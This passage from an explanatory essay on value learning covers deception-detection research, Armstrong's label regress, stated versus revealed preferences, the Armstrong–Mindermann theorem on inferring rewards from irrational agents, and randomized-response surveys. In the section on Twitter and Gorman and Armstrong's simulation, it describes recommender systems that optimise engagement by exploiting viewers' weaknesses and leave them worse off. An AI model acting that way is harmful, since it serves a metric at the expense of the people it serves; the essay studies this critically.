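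People can also be consistent in their choices and wrong about what drives them. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who had completed all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them, and compared their reports with the weights fitted to their choices. The reports and weights differed most among the people with the most consistent answers, who relied on only a few features but reported using more. The evidence is weak, since the difference between groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.05) and did not appear when the researchers used rankings or written explanations instead. A feature that only decides close calls may also matter to someone but hardly show in their choices.

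Someone who lies consistently also passes any test that compares his answers with one another. A developer who removed inconsistent annotators would keep an egg buyer who only wants to seem kind, and might remove a neighbour who honestly can't decide whether the hens are worth the extra money.

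## Why filtering out lies and biases means asking people again

To catch the egg buyer who only wants to seem kind, a developer needs a filter that detects insincerity itself. The developer could collect statements with labels such as "honest", "lie" and "half-truth", train a model to tell them apart, and run it on what people say about their values. They could then discard the suspicious answers, or weight each answer by the estimated chance that it is honest.

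Armstrong objected that the labels are human answers too. Whoever says "He is lying about the hens" can also lie, be prejudiced or say the opposite next week. The developer could filter the labels, but that filter would need its own labels. A filter for biases has the same problem, since somebody has to mark which answers are biased.

### Who could supply the labels

The speaker usually knows better than anyone whether a statement was a lie, but someone who lied to look kind has the same reason to deny it afterwards. People's labels of their own lies are more useful when they have no such reason, for example when they lied only because a researcher asked them to. In *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) had about 1,000 people write a true account of something that happened to them, such as a job interview or a speeding fine, and another version with lies mixed in.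 The participants then marked their own lies, which typically made up a third of the deceptive version.

Even labels like these can be puzzling. In an earlier experiment that Loconte and Kleinberg describe, people wrote about their friends and then marked the deceptive parts. Participants told to lie marked 37% of what they had written, but those told to be honest still marked 29%.

Another person has less reason to protect the speaker, but people are bad at recognising lies. In *DecOp*, by Capuozzo, Lauriola and colleagues (2020), 200 people judged whether written opinions on moral and political topics were sincere. They were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Half of the opinions were false, yet the Italians accepted 79% of them and the Americans 63%. A model trained on such labels would mostly learn which statements sound honest. The labeller's own views can also bias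 the labels, since someone who thinks nobody really cares about hens will mark every claim to care about them as a lie. Researchers still often use such labels. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports and found that 26% relied on inferred labels, such as paid raters' impressions or judges' rulings in court.

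An experimenter who tells people when to lie doesn't have to ask anyone whether a statement was a lie. Capuozzo and colleagues collected the opinions in DecOp this way. They asked 500 Americans and 500 Italians to write about abortion, cannabis, euthanasia, gay marriage and migration. Each person gave their real opinion on two or three of the topics and invented a convincing false one on the others. This produced 5,000 opinions, half real and half false.

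To get these labels, the experimenter has to replace real lies with lies told on request. The woman who conceals that she would be upset by black neighbours is afraid of what people will think of her, whereas an American who invented an opinion for DecOp had permission to lie, earned 25 cents and had nothing to hide. The labels also depend on people following the instructions, because nobody can look up what a participant really thinks about abortion. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (Borgese, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) brings together 41 public collections of true and deceptive statements. In more than half of them (22), the label is clear but nobody can verify the individual statements.

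### What detectors achieve

A developer could skip the labels and ask a current language model which statements are lies. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 700 statements, with instructions based on seven theories of deception. The models were right 54.6% of the time, about as often as people are.

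The statements in that test most like statements of value were 200 claims to like or dislike an acquaintance. Changing the theory behind the models' instructions greatly changed how many of these claims they accepted as true, but hardly changed their accuracy. With instructions based on a theory that people are honest by default, the models accepted 91% of the claims and judged 51% correctly. With instructions to look for details and complications, which are supposedly signs of honesty, they accepted 41% and judged 52% correctly.

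GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, has done better on the same collection of claims. The blogger philosophybear gave it pairs of claims by the same speaker, one true and one false, and asked which was the lie. The claims in each pair were either both about liking someone or both about disliking someone. The model chose correctly for 69% of the pairs. Picking the lie from a pair is easier than judging a single statement, and under the usual statistical assumptions this corresponds to about 64% on single statements. People who had watched videos of the speakers, with sound, were right 51.8% of the time.

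The blogger philosophybear also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations (the numbers a network computes while processing text) of a much smaller model, Ministral-3-8B. The classifier correctly classified 75% of single statements and 87% of pairs. When it also had the speaker's other two statements and their labels, it got 94% of pairs right, though philosophybear treats that figure as provisional because information about the answers may have leaked in. So a transcript can contain signs of what a speaker really feels even when people can't see them. But the classifier did best when it had other statements that someone had already labeled as true or false. DecOp shows the same pattern. Models trained on four of its topics and tested on the fifth were right 69% to 82% of the time, and models that could compare an opinion with a sincere one by the same writer were right 77% to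 90% of the time.

Loconte and colleagues estimate an average accuracy of 74.4% across 3,653 detectors of many kinds. Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical methods, but the researchers searched for studies in March 2025, so their results don't cover models from 2026.

A filter of that quality would still help. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers about values are lies, and a detector correctly classifies 74% of the lies and 74% of the honest answers. Removing the answers it flags as lies cuts the share of lies from 10% to under 4%. But it removes 234 honest answers along with 74 lies, so about three-quarters of the removed answers are sincere. Losing them does little harm if they are a random sample of the honest answers, but a lot if they come mostly from people who write tersely or hold unusual views, because the remaining data then underrepresents those people.

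A detector that rarely flags a statement as a lie has the opposite fault. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that several advanced models of the time, including o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, were good at recognising true statements but poor at recognising lies. A filter built on them would miss most of the lies.

### When the lies are of a new kind

These averages come mostly from testing detectors on the same kind of statement they were trained on. In a 2023 experiment by Loconte and others, a version of the language model FLAN-T5 was trained on true and false opinions, memories and plans. It was 79% accurate on new examples of the same kinds, but no better than chance on a kind missing from its training. In the larger review, testing on a different dataset lowered accuracy by only about five points on average, so detectors don't always fail this badly. But a developer can't tell in advance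 whether a detector will.

Detectors may fail because they learn patterns specific to one experiment. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, suspect this happened with DecOp, where their best model scored close to 0.8 and guessing would score about 0.5. They built a collection of arguments called DeFaBel, in which an argument counts as deceptive if it contradicts what its writer believes, whether or not it is factually correct. For example, someone who thinks camels store water in their humps is being deceptive when they argue, correctly, that the humps store fat.

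In the later German and English versions, each participant saw ten statements, chose the one they believed most strongly, confirmed the choice and gave their reasons. They then wrote one argument for that statement and one for its opposite. None of the supposed verbal signs of lying, such as fewer words or fewer uses of "I", was significantly related to deception. Neither detectors trained on these arguments nor a language model prompted to identify the deceptive ones did much better than guessing.

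The small language models tested, such as Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini, also accepted most of the deceptive arguments. Velutharambath and colleagues examined the explanations Mistral gave when it missed lies in DeFaBel and similar collections, and found that they often cited the writer's expression of personal beliefs and values as a sign of sincerity. A filter that did this would be most likely to accept false statements about people's values, which are the statements a value learner needs it to check.

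DeFaBel may be an unfairly hard test. Its participants wrote persuasive arguments on request, and people defending an assigned side may show no more signs of insincerity than people who believe what they argue. DeFaBel also still depends on asking people, because the only evidence of what participants believed is what they reported. For the first version, the researchers asked participants about their beliefs *after* they had written their arguments, and later worried that the writing might have changed those beliefs. Such a change would have made the labels wrong even if everyone had answered honestly.

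Real lies also tend to be mixed with truth. Loconte and Kleinberg trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B, to tell their participants' honest accounts from the versions with lies mixed in, and it was right 64% of the time at best. A person who exaggerates how much they give to charity may get every other detail right.

### Learning from lies about facts

Armstrong's idea is to train a detector on lies about facts and then run it on statements about values. This would avoid the need for human labels. Records often contradict lies about facts, so the developer would not have to ask people to say who was lying.

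He arrived at the idea by asking how we can sometimes see that someone is pretending to have a value if observation cannot settle what a person's values are. His explanation is that people carry a model of their own values and use much the same model to understand others. Their values therefore feel to them like facts, so he assumes that lying about values resembles lying about facts. A false claim about a value should then produce the same signs as a false claim about where they were last night.

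The proposal also needs a detector that works on facts. Two of the collections that Markowitz and Levine used contain interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. The false denials are the right sort of lies, since they concern a fact and the students told them to protect themselves. In the larger collection, 94 of 112 denials were honest, so believing everyone would have been right 84% of the time. The best average score for any of the theories was about 74%. This is weak evidence, because there were only 18 lies, the models had no examples to learn from and they saw only transcripts. Trained detectors can do well on narrow factual topics. But only about one in eight of the reports in the review by Loconte and colleagues used material in which researchers could verify every statement, so there is less to train on than the proposal suggests.

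The assumption that the signs of lying carry over from facts to values looks doubtful. FLAN-T5's failure on an unfamiliar kind of statement counts against it, because memories are closer to factual claims and opinions are closer to values. Loconte and colleagues also mention detectors that worked on false opinions but failed on false statements of intention. If the signs of lying do not carry over from opinions to plans, we have little reason to expect them to carry over from facts to values.

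The blogger's experiment shows that a detector can go wrong even within one subject. When philosophybear trained the classifier only on claims to like someone and tested it on claims to dislike someone, it did significantly worse than chance. It seems to have been measuring warmth, which was highest in sincere claims to like someone, followed by false claims to like someone, false claims to dislike someone, and then sincere claims to dislike someone. A detector that has learned to label the colder claims to like someone as lies will also label the colder claims to dislike someone as lies, even though those are the sincere ones.

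A detector of hidden feelings might be more useful to a value learner than a lie detector, since it would reveal how the speaker feels and not just that they are hiding something. But the detector could learn this only because the speakers had said which people they really liked. Its labels were again human answers, from people who had little reason to lie to the researchers.

Armstrong's proposal could still work with recordings of faces and voices, which the text detectors did not have. However, the observers who watched the videos did barely better than chance. Everyday experience may mislead us, because we remember the people whose pretence was obvious and never find out about those who pretended well. Nobody seems to have tried the full proposal with a current model. Testing whether it worked would require some known lies about values, and people would have to identify those lies.

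Even a perfect filter for lies would miss sincere mistakes, since people who have deceived themselves are not lying. It also wouldn't help with answers that are honest but vague. As one reader told Armstrong, "I value animals" reveals very little until the speaker compares animals with something else, such as economic growth.

### Does the regress matter?

Philosophers call a regress vicious if its first step depends on completing a chain that never ends. Armstrong's regress would be vicious if a label were worthless until somebody had checked the labeller, somebody else had checked the checker, and so on. We do not require this of other evidence. For example, a journalist who doubts a minister's account asks a civil servant. The civil servant may also lie, but probably not for the same reason, so the account is better supported if the two agree.

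Labels can improve on answers in the same way when the two go wrong for different reasons. The egg buyer's sister may be unfair to him, but she gains nothing by making him look kind. If she says that he talks about hens only when he has guests, her statement is evidence even though nobody has filtered it. A filter that relies on fallible people can therefore still reduce the number of lies, so the regress does little to strengthen the weak conclusion that answers are imperfect evidence.

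Armstrong partly agreed. He proposed that developers first train an AI system to recognise the main emotions and the stories people tell about themselves, and only then let it interpret people's statements about their values. People would still have to label the emotions, but he argued that some human answers are more useful than others, and that people recognise emotions imperfectly but better than chance. This is a reason to choose carefully which questions to ask people, but the method would still have to start with their answers.

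The regress does support the strong conclusion, that answers alone cannot define a person's values. If two developers disagree about whether to trust the egg buyer or his sister, they could ask a neighbour, but they would then have to decide how far to trust the neighbour. They could check a lie about cheating against a record of who cheated, but for values they eventually have to take somebody's word. Their reason for accepting that person's word is a judgement about people that does not come from the answers.

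This is most dangerous when the labellers share the speaker's fault. Suppose nearly everyone overstates how much they care about animals, and believes other people who do the same. The labellers will then mark these exaggerations as honest. If a man truthfully says he has never thought about hens, they may think he is posing, and the filter will learn to discard his answer.

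## Whether behaviour is a better guide than speech

A developer who can't tell which answers are honest could stop asking and watch what people do. If the egg buyer says he cares about hens but buys caged eggs every week, his receipts seem more trustworthy than his words, because buying eggs just to mislead someone would cost him money. Companies that recommend films and posts already reason this way. Netflix began with the ratings that customers gave to DVDs, but *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) reports that the company found the preferences revealed by their behaviour more useful for its business.

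### Paying to stop a shock

*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) reports a Cambridge experiment that found a very large gap between what people said they would do and what they did. The researchers gave 20 people £20 each and told them that another participant was about to receive 20 painful electric shocks. Before each shock, the people with the money could spend up to £1 to weaken it, and the full £1 stopped it. At the end, a random multiplier could turn whatever they had left into as much as £200. They met the other participant, felt a mild sample shock themselves, and watched the results of their choices on video. In fact, the other participant was working with the researchers, and the videos were prerecorded. Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do.

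On average, people who only imagined the choice said they would keep £1.53 of the £20, while those who faced it kept £12.52. Only 7% of the first group said they would keep anything, but everyone in the second group did. Of 88 other people asked to predict the result, 74% expected participants to keep less money when the shocks were real.

The two groups did not answer quite the same question, so this is not a clear win for behaviour. People given the written version had to say whether they would spend the £20 to stop the shocks or keep the money. The reported average and spread are what we would see if two of the 26 kept everything and the rest kept nothing. Someone who would have paid to make the shocks milder had no obvious way to say so.

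A second study suggests that how the question was posed mattered a great deal. FeldmanHall and colleagues wrote three more imaginary versions, each more realistic than the last, and people kept more money as the realism increased. In the most realistic version, 15 people met the other participant, felt the sample shock and made all 20 choices, knowing that both the money and the shocks were imaginary. They kept almost exactly as much as the people with real money. The group was small, but a developer might learn as much from asking a detailed question as from watching what people do.

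The real choices need interpreting too. Someone who keeps £12 may not care much about a stranger's pain, or may care but give in to temptation, as a dieter does with cake.

People do not always act more selfishly than they say they would. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018), 192 students stood in front of cages and were told that five mice would receive a painful shock unless they pressed a button to send it to a single mouse instead. The machine never delivered any shocks. Of these students, 16% left the five mice to be shocked, compared with 34% of the 83 students who were only asked to imagine the choice. Students' answers to ten similar dilemmas on paper did not predict what they did in the laboratory.

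In a later experiment, 794 volunteers could let two people receive a real shock or redirect it to a third person. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports that answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted these choices, though Bostyn, who helped run the experiment, calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. When participants faced the same choice again, about a third reversed their decision. The researchers asked why, and most of those who switched said they were trying to share the pain fairly. Without that explanation, an observer might have mistaken the reversals for the lack of a settled view.

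### What Twitter users stop to read

Behaviour did worse in a study of Twitter. The site chose which tweets to show by predicting which ones each user would engage with, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) had 806 users install a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter had picked for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

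The resulting paper, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, reports that users liked Twitter's picks slightly better overall than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political tweets Twitter picked less than the political tweets among the newest ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political picks were also much angrier (0.75 standard deviations), and Twitter's picks in general left people feeling worse about their political opponents. Yet in Twitter's own earlier experiments, people spent more time on the site when it ranked tweets by predicted engagement.

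A likely explanation is that people reply to things that infuriate them. A reply shows that a tweet held someone's attention, and the ranking system counts this as evidence that they want more like it. Following an account is also behaviour, but it is usually more deliberate, and on politics it seems to have been the better guide. A developer who learns from behaviour therefore still has to choose which behaviour to use.

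The differences in ratings are small, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. People's stated preferences were not obviously admirable either. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by that person's own ratings and kept the top ten. These ten were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, but almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. They included about as many attacks on the other side as Twitter's selection did.

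Most readers judge these studies by opposite standards. With the shocks, they think the money participants kept shows their real values and the generosity they imagined was an error. With Twitter, they believe the survey answers and treat the angry replies as the error. Both judgements may well be right, but a record of what each person said and did isn't enough to justify switching standards.

Gorman and Armstrong illustrate the problem with a simulated system that recommends one video a day. Each video has five features that viewers may like, such as its genre and storyline, and five that exploit their weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The chance that someone watches to the end is

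exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²),

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the viewer's preferences, and Δ_p is its distance from their weaknesses. A video is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to the viewer, compared with 0 for doing something else. A system that knew everything about its viewers and tried to get videos watched succeeded about 77% of the time, and left viewers worse off by about 2.4 units a day. One that chose whichever video the viewer would like best got only 46% of its choices watched, but left viewers about 3 units better off. Systems that started out knowing less and learned from what people watched became more and more like the first one.

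The simulation assumes that cliffhangers are worth nothing to the viewer, so it does not prove that real recommendations do harm. But the formula for watching treats the two distances the same way. If we swapped the labels, so that people truly valued cliffhangers and were merely tempted by good storylines, they would watch the same videos, and the viewing records could not show which description was correct.

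### Many values behind the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this happens with all behaviour. In their model, a person's values are a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p, which represents the person's rationality and biases, turns R into a *policy* π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if p(R) = π.

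The observer in this model already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Even so, by the first theorem, *any* reward function fits the policy, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores whatever reward function it receives and always produces the egg buyer's actual behaviour. This planner produces the same behaviour even with a reward function on which he cares only about the colour of the box. Since it does so with every other reward function too, his behaviour rules none of them out.

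Under Bayes' rule, evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it was more likely under the first. Two readings of a person that produce the same policy make every observation equally likely, so more observations don't change the odds between them.

The planner in the proof is strange, but there are more orderly alternatives. Suppose the egg buyer takes free-range eggs when the labels are clear and caged eggs when the labels are confusing. Most of us would say that he wants free-range eggs and sometimes misreads the box. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other readings, which they call degenerate. The last two columns of the table show the box that a machine serving his values should buy him.

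| Reading | What each box is worth to him | How he chooses | Clear labels | Confusing labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Free-range 1, caged 0 | Picks the better box, but misreads confusing labels | Free-range | Free-range |
| Indifferent | Both 0 | Follows a fixed habit | Either | Either |
| Perfectly rational | The box he takes 1, the other 0 | Always picks the better box | Free-range | Caged |
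| Perfectly anti-rational | The box he takes −1, the other 0 | Always picks the worse box | Caged | Free-range |

All four readings predict his shopping perfectly, but each gives the machine different instructions. The machine can't simply play safe either. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and others about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the machine does, it will fall short of the best possible result under some reward function. That shortfall will be at least half the largest one possible for any behaviour under any reward function.

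### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits their data. This preference might seem to rule out degenerate readings of behaviour, since the hypothesis that a man always acts against his own wants sounds very contrived.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Suppose the shortest program for the egg buyer's whole policy has a million characters. We can turn any planner and reward function that fit him into a program for his policy by adding an instruction to apply the first to the second. If that instruction takes 50 characters, no pair that fits him can be described in fewer than 999,950. We can describe the indifferent reading by adding a note to the million-character program that he values nothing and simply behaves this way. If the note also takes 50 characters,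 the indifferent reading is at most 100 characters longer than the shortest possible reading. The rational and anti-rational readings are about as short, for the same reason.

The everyday reading probably needs more information, because it has to include everything he does and also which of those things are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out how much detail this involves. Irrelevant numbers seem to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of someone's biases would have to include such differences. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so the information can't all come from his behaviour. This part of the argument is a conjecture.

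Even if the conjecture is wrong and the everyday reading is as short as any other, we can't use a preference for simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Suppose we reverse both halves of the everyday reading, so that the egg buyer wants caged eggs and usually picks the wrong box, but gets what he wants when the labels confuse him. The two reversals cancel out, so his behaviour is unchanged, and they add only a few characters to the description.

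The proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as "reverse this" are short. Someone could invent a language that expresses the everyday reading in a single character, but they would already have to know which reading was right. Other measures of simplicity are not obviously better. Counting a program's running time gives much the same result. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate readings in the table, but it would allow mixtures of them, such as one in which a man is indifferent on weekdays and perfectly rational at weekends.

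In an online reply, one critic argued that simplicity might be enough, and the discussion turned to physics. A physicist also has to divide what she sees into two parts, the laws of nature and the starting conditions. She could fold the starting conditions into the laws and get a degenerate theory that is just as short. Physicists still seem able to separate the two, partly because they can set up many small systems with different starting conditions and watch the same laws at work in each. We can't do the same with the egg buyer, because nobody can give him another person's values and see what his planner does with them.

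### Speech is behaviour too

Asking people doesn't avoid this problem, because talking is also behaviour, and a policy already includes every answer a person would give to every question. Suppose the egg buyer says "I care about hens". On the rational reading, he values saying so. On the anti-rational reading, he hates saying so and can't stop himself. His answers are evidence of his values only under a normative assumption that links the two, such as that he is usually honest.

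Armstrong used a small example to explore one such assumption, that people's expressions of regret are accurate. A woman has an even chance of being given a sword or an iPhone. She would say she was happy if she got the sword and unhappy if she got the iPhone.

The gift recipient's reward function contains a number for how much more she values the sword than the iPhone, and others for how much she wants to say she is happy after each gift. She has no control over which gift she gets, so her statements constrain only the numbers for what she wants to say. If Armstrong allows only two planners, one fully rational and one fully anti-rational, four kinds of interpretation fit what she says.

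| What she prefers | Her planner | What she is trying to do | If her stated regret is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Rational | Tell the truth | Still possible |
| iPhone | Rational | Lie | Ruled out |
| Sword | Anti-rational | Lie | Still possible |
| iPhone | Anti-rational | Tell the truth | Ruled out |

The assumption establishes that she prefers the sword, as one would hope. But it doesn't rule out that she wants everyone to think she prefers the iPhone and blurts out the truth both times by accident. The assumption requires only that what she says is accurate, whether or not she means it to be.

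Observing more of her behaviour can now help. Suppose she can also affect her chances of getting the sword. If she works to get it and then says she is happy with it, a single rational planner explains both. To keep reading her as a failed liar, we would need a more complicated planner that is good at getting gifts and hopeless at talking about them. After many variations on the experiment, a preference for simpler explanations would start to favour the reading that she is rational and honest. Simplicity could not do this without the assumption that fixes the direction of one preference, because the opposite of any reading is about as simple.

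The assumption is often false. If the iPhone came from a beloved but formal aunt who is standing in the room, the woman may well say she is delighted with it even if she isn't. A developer would need to list the situations in which people's expressions of regret are sincere. A long list of exceptions brings back the original difficulty, because complicated readings of her behaviour are no longer noticeably more complicated than the others. Armstrong considered looking for signs of real regret in the brain and body, or asking people which expressions of regret are genuine, though asking means trusting another set of answers. He also warned that a system built on this assumption alone might try to minimise regret, either by giving people what they want or by making sure they never found out what they had missed.

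Armstrong thinks normative assumptions are part of the definition of a person's values, and that we should judge these assumptions by whether they lead to a definition we can accept. We accept the assumption about regret when the woman is alone and reject it when her aunt is there, so we must already have some idea of what she wants.

### Emotions and the stories people tell

Armstrong then looked for assumptions that capture more of how people understand themselves. He noticed that people express two kinds of regret. A man who is sorry that it rained on his picnic reveals something about what he wanted. If he says "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it", he also reveals something about his planner, because he is saying that he doesn't always do what serves his aims.

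Another assumption, which he also used to explain why anchoring seems like a bias, is that people's values are whatever fits their stories about a few strong emotions. A small, isolated preference, such as always stepping over the cracks in the pavement, does not fit such a story, and most people feel they could lose it without becoming someone else.

Armstrong expected that teaching a system these emotions and stories first would be more stable than training it on answers alone. He also hoped it might bring out values that people would endorse if they knew about them. He offered no test of either idea.

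Suppose such a system sees the egg buyer blush when a friend opens his fridge and finds caged eggs. The blush would give it a reason, which his receipts could not, to treat the purchase as a lapse from his values. But he may be ashamed of what happened to the hens or of what his friend thinks of him. If he feels just as uneasy when he opens the fridge alone, he is more likely to be concerned for the hens. This inference also assumes that people feel less shame about their reputation when nobody is looking.

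Armstrong admitted that other people could explain the same behaviour differently. He and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans tend to explain people's actions by their character, while Indians give more weight to circumstances. An American told that a man bought caged eggs might conclude that he doesn't care about hens, while an Indian might conclude that he was short of money. In the model's terms, they would give him different reward functions.

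### How people read one another

An obvious objection to the theorem is that people do what it rules out. They work out what their friends want by watching them, and the friends often confirm it. People can also use these conclusions to predict what their friends will do next.

Armstrong accepts all of this. He thinks evolution gave people very similar models of one another's motives, so when a woman decides that her brother wants to be left alone, and he agrees, both are relying on the same assumptions. The theorem shows only that these assumptions do not come from the behaviour itself.

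Successful predictions are weaker evidence of what someone wants than they seem. Suppose someone believes that the egg buyer wants free-range eggs and correctly predicts his next ten purchases. This is good evidence that the buyer will keep buying free-range eggs. But someone who believed that the buyer wanted caged eggs, but that he always picked the wrong box, would have made the same ten predictions. If the buyer says that he wants free-range eggs, that is further evidence that he does, assuming that he is honest and knows his own mind.

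Gorman and Armstrong give examples of assumptions that most people would never think to state. One is that a man who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Others are about which of a person's own preferences matter more when they conflict, for example moral values over tastes in food. They doubt anyone could write out a full list by hand. Borrowing a term from machine learning, they say learning human values must be at least "semi-supervised", with people supplying some of the labels.

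Developers often supply such assumptions without realising it. Armstrong's example is a programmer who builds a detector for clickbait, headlines that people click on but do not really want to read. She collects examples, trains a model and adjusts it until the results look right. She can't identify unwanted headlines from clicks alone, so she uses her own sense of what readers want, first to choose the examples and then to decide when the model is good enough. This works well because her readers would mostly agree with her. Something similar would be true of an engineer at Twitter who decided that angry replies shouldn't count.

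Armstrong expects this shared sense to be reliable only in familiar situations. He says the world of *Star Trek* is more familiar than seventh-century China, because its aliens are slight exaggerations of modern people. The shared sense might fail altogether for people who had altered their own minds, or in a world that a powerful AI system had transformed. A developer who had not stated her assumptions would have no particular reason to notice the failure.

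### The principle of charity

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked how we could understand a stranger's language. Suppose a man looks out at a clear sky and utters a sentence we have translated as "It is raining". Either he has a false belief about the weather or we have mistranslated him. We can't work out what he believes without knowing what his words mean, or vice versa. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in the 1970s that we can interpret speakers only by assuming that they are mostly right and consistent by our own standards, an assumption called the *principle of charity*.

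Applied to values, charity is the very general normative assumption that we should prefer interpretations in which a person wants intelligible things and is fairly good at getting them. The anti-rational egg buyer fails this test because he gets everything wrong, and the indifferent one fails because he wants nothing. Charity also gives us a reason to believe most of what people say about themselves. On this assumption, the woman with the sword is probably an honest person who likes swords, because it is much less charitable to interpret her as a liar who fails every time.

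Davidson thought that interpreting others requires charity. He held that if we can't interpret a creature as mostly consistent and mostly right by our standards, we have no reason to think it has beliefs at all. If this is correct, the degenerate readings are not rival accounts of the egg buyer's values, because a man who was wrong about everything would have no values.

But if we interpret people too charitably, we treat them as perfectly rational and conclude that the egg buyer wanted caged eggs whenever the labels were confusing. To avoid this, we have to allow for some mistakes. Richard Grandy, another philosopher, proposed attributing to people the mistakes we could imagine making in their place. This works well for the confusing labels, since anyone can misread a box. It works less well when people differ about which mistakes they can imagine making, and it makes the interpreter's own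 mind the standard.

### Are the strange readings worth worrying about?

Many people respond to the theorem by saying that nobody could seriously believe the degenerate readings, so they don't need to be ruled out. One of Armstrong's readers compared values to the files on a computer. A complete physical description of the machine would not mention files, and one could prove in the same way that no set of files follows from it, yet computers plainly have files. We need only a rough rule to identify them, such as that the files are whatever appears in the file viewer. The reader suggested a similar rule for people, that what they do serves their values better than most of the alternatives would. Someone else observed that even predicting tomorrow's sunrise requires assuming that the future will be like the past, and that nobody worries about this assumption.

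Armstrong thinks he and his critics have little real disagreement. He says values can't be deduced from behaviour without an assumption, and they reply that the assumption is obviously true. Either way, a developer would have to build the assumption in.

The critics are right that a developer can safely dismiss the anti-rational egg buyer. This makes the theorem less alarming than it sounds, but the difficulty remains because some of the other readings are sensible. The egg buyer may care about hens and be weak-willed, or he may care about money and want to look kind. On either reading he wants intelligible things and is reasonably good at getting them, and people of both kinds exist. The reader's rule for values does not determine which reading is right. A file viewer shows everyone the same list, whereas people who know the egg buyer well may disagree about what he cares about.

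The theorem also covers only what people do and say, and there may be other evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has to match his bet or give up the hand. Her hand would almost always win, but Bob's confidence suggests he may have the one hand that beats it. She matches the bet. She may want his money and be trusting the odds, or she may be attracted to him, hope to flatter him by losing, and be trusting his confidence. We can't tell which from this one decision, but if we could read the procedure in her head, we could see whether it used her cards or his manner, and whether she acted because she expected to win or to lose.

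This would be a kind of evidence that watching and asking don't provide. The example is easy to follow because Armstrong and Mindermann write Alice's procedure as a short program in which one quantity is labelled "card estimate". Brain activity has no such labels, so to find out which part of it was Alice's estimate of her cards, a neuroscientist would probably begin by showing her different hands and asking how good she thought they were.

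## What can be recovered from answers that are sometimes false

Even answers that are often false can be useful evidence, given an assumption about how people's values turn into words and actions. Similarly, a doctor can use a test that gives false positives if she knows how often it gives them. That such answers can be useful is the main reply to the weak conclusion that answers are imperfect evidence.

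### What a "yes" is worth

Suppose 90% of people who care about hens say "yes" when asked if they care, and 30% of people who don't care also say "yes". A researcher thinks the egg buyer is equally likely to belong to either group. Out of 200 people like him, 100 care and 90 of them say "yes", and 30 of the 100 who don't care also say "yes". So 90 of the 120 "yes" answers are true, and the buyer's "yes" raises the chance that he cares from 50% to 75%. A "no" would have lowered it to 12.5%.

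More answers help if their errors are unrelated. Three independent "yes" answers would raise the chance to 96%. Answers are not independent if they all come from a wish to look kind.

An answer is informative only if people who care about something give that answer at a different rate from people who don't. If both groups said "yes" 90% of the time, a "yes" would be uninformative. By contrast, a man who always lied in answer to yes-or-no questions would be as informative as one who never did, provided the researcher knew which he was.

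The same reasoning can correct a survey. Let y be the share of all respondents who say "yes", t the share of people with the value who say "yes", and f the share of people without it who say "yes". The share h who really have the value is then

h = (y − f) / (t − f).

Suppose 60% of people say "yes", including 90% of those who care about hens (t) and 30% of those who don't (f). Then half of the population cares about hens. If f is 50% instead, only a quarter does. With t fixed at 90%, the true share could be anywhere from zero to two-thirds, depending on f, and surveying more people wouldn't narrow that range.

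So the reply works only if the researcher can tell how often people answer falsely. Researchers have tried to set that rate in advance, lower it by paying people to answer honestly, and estimate it from how closely several people's answers agree.

### Errors that the researcher controls

*Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) proposes making answers unreliable on purpose. Suppose a spinner lands on "I care about hens" 70% of the time and on "I don't care about hens" 30% of the time. The respondent spins it where the interviewer can't see, and says only whether the statement is true of them.

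If 42% say "yes", the researcher can use the formula above with t = 0.7 and f = 0.3, because the spinner sets both rates. The result is (0.42 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.3, so 30% care about hens. But the interviewer learns little about any one person, because only half of the people who say "yes" care about hens. The other half don't care and got the other statement.

With these numbers, protecting privacy this way requires about seven times as many respondents as a direct question would need if everyone answered it honestly. Warner compared the two methods for a survey of 1,000 people, 60% of whom belong to the sensitive group. If a tenth of that group would deny their membership when asked directly, the 70% spinner reduces the average squared error by 60%. If only a twentieth would deny it, the direct question has the smaller error.

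These calculations assume that everyone follows the spinner honestly. Warner also noted that a device that makes people tell the truth 20% of the time is as good as one that makes them tell it 80% of the time. The researcher chose the device, so they know to reverse the answers.

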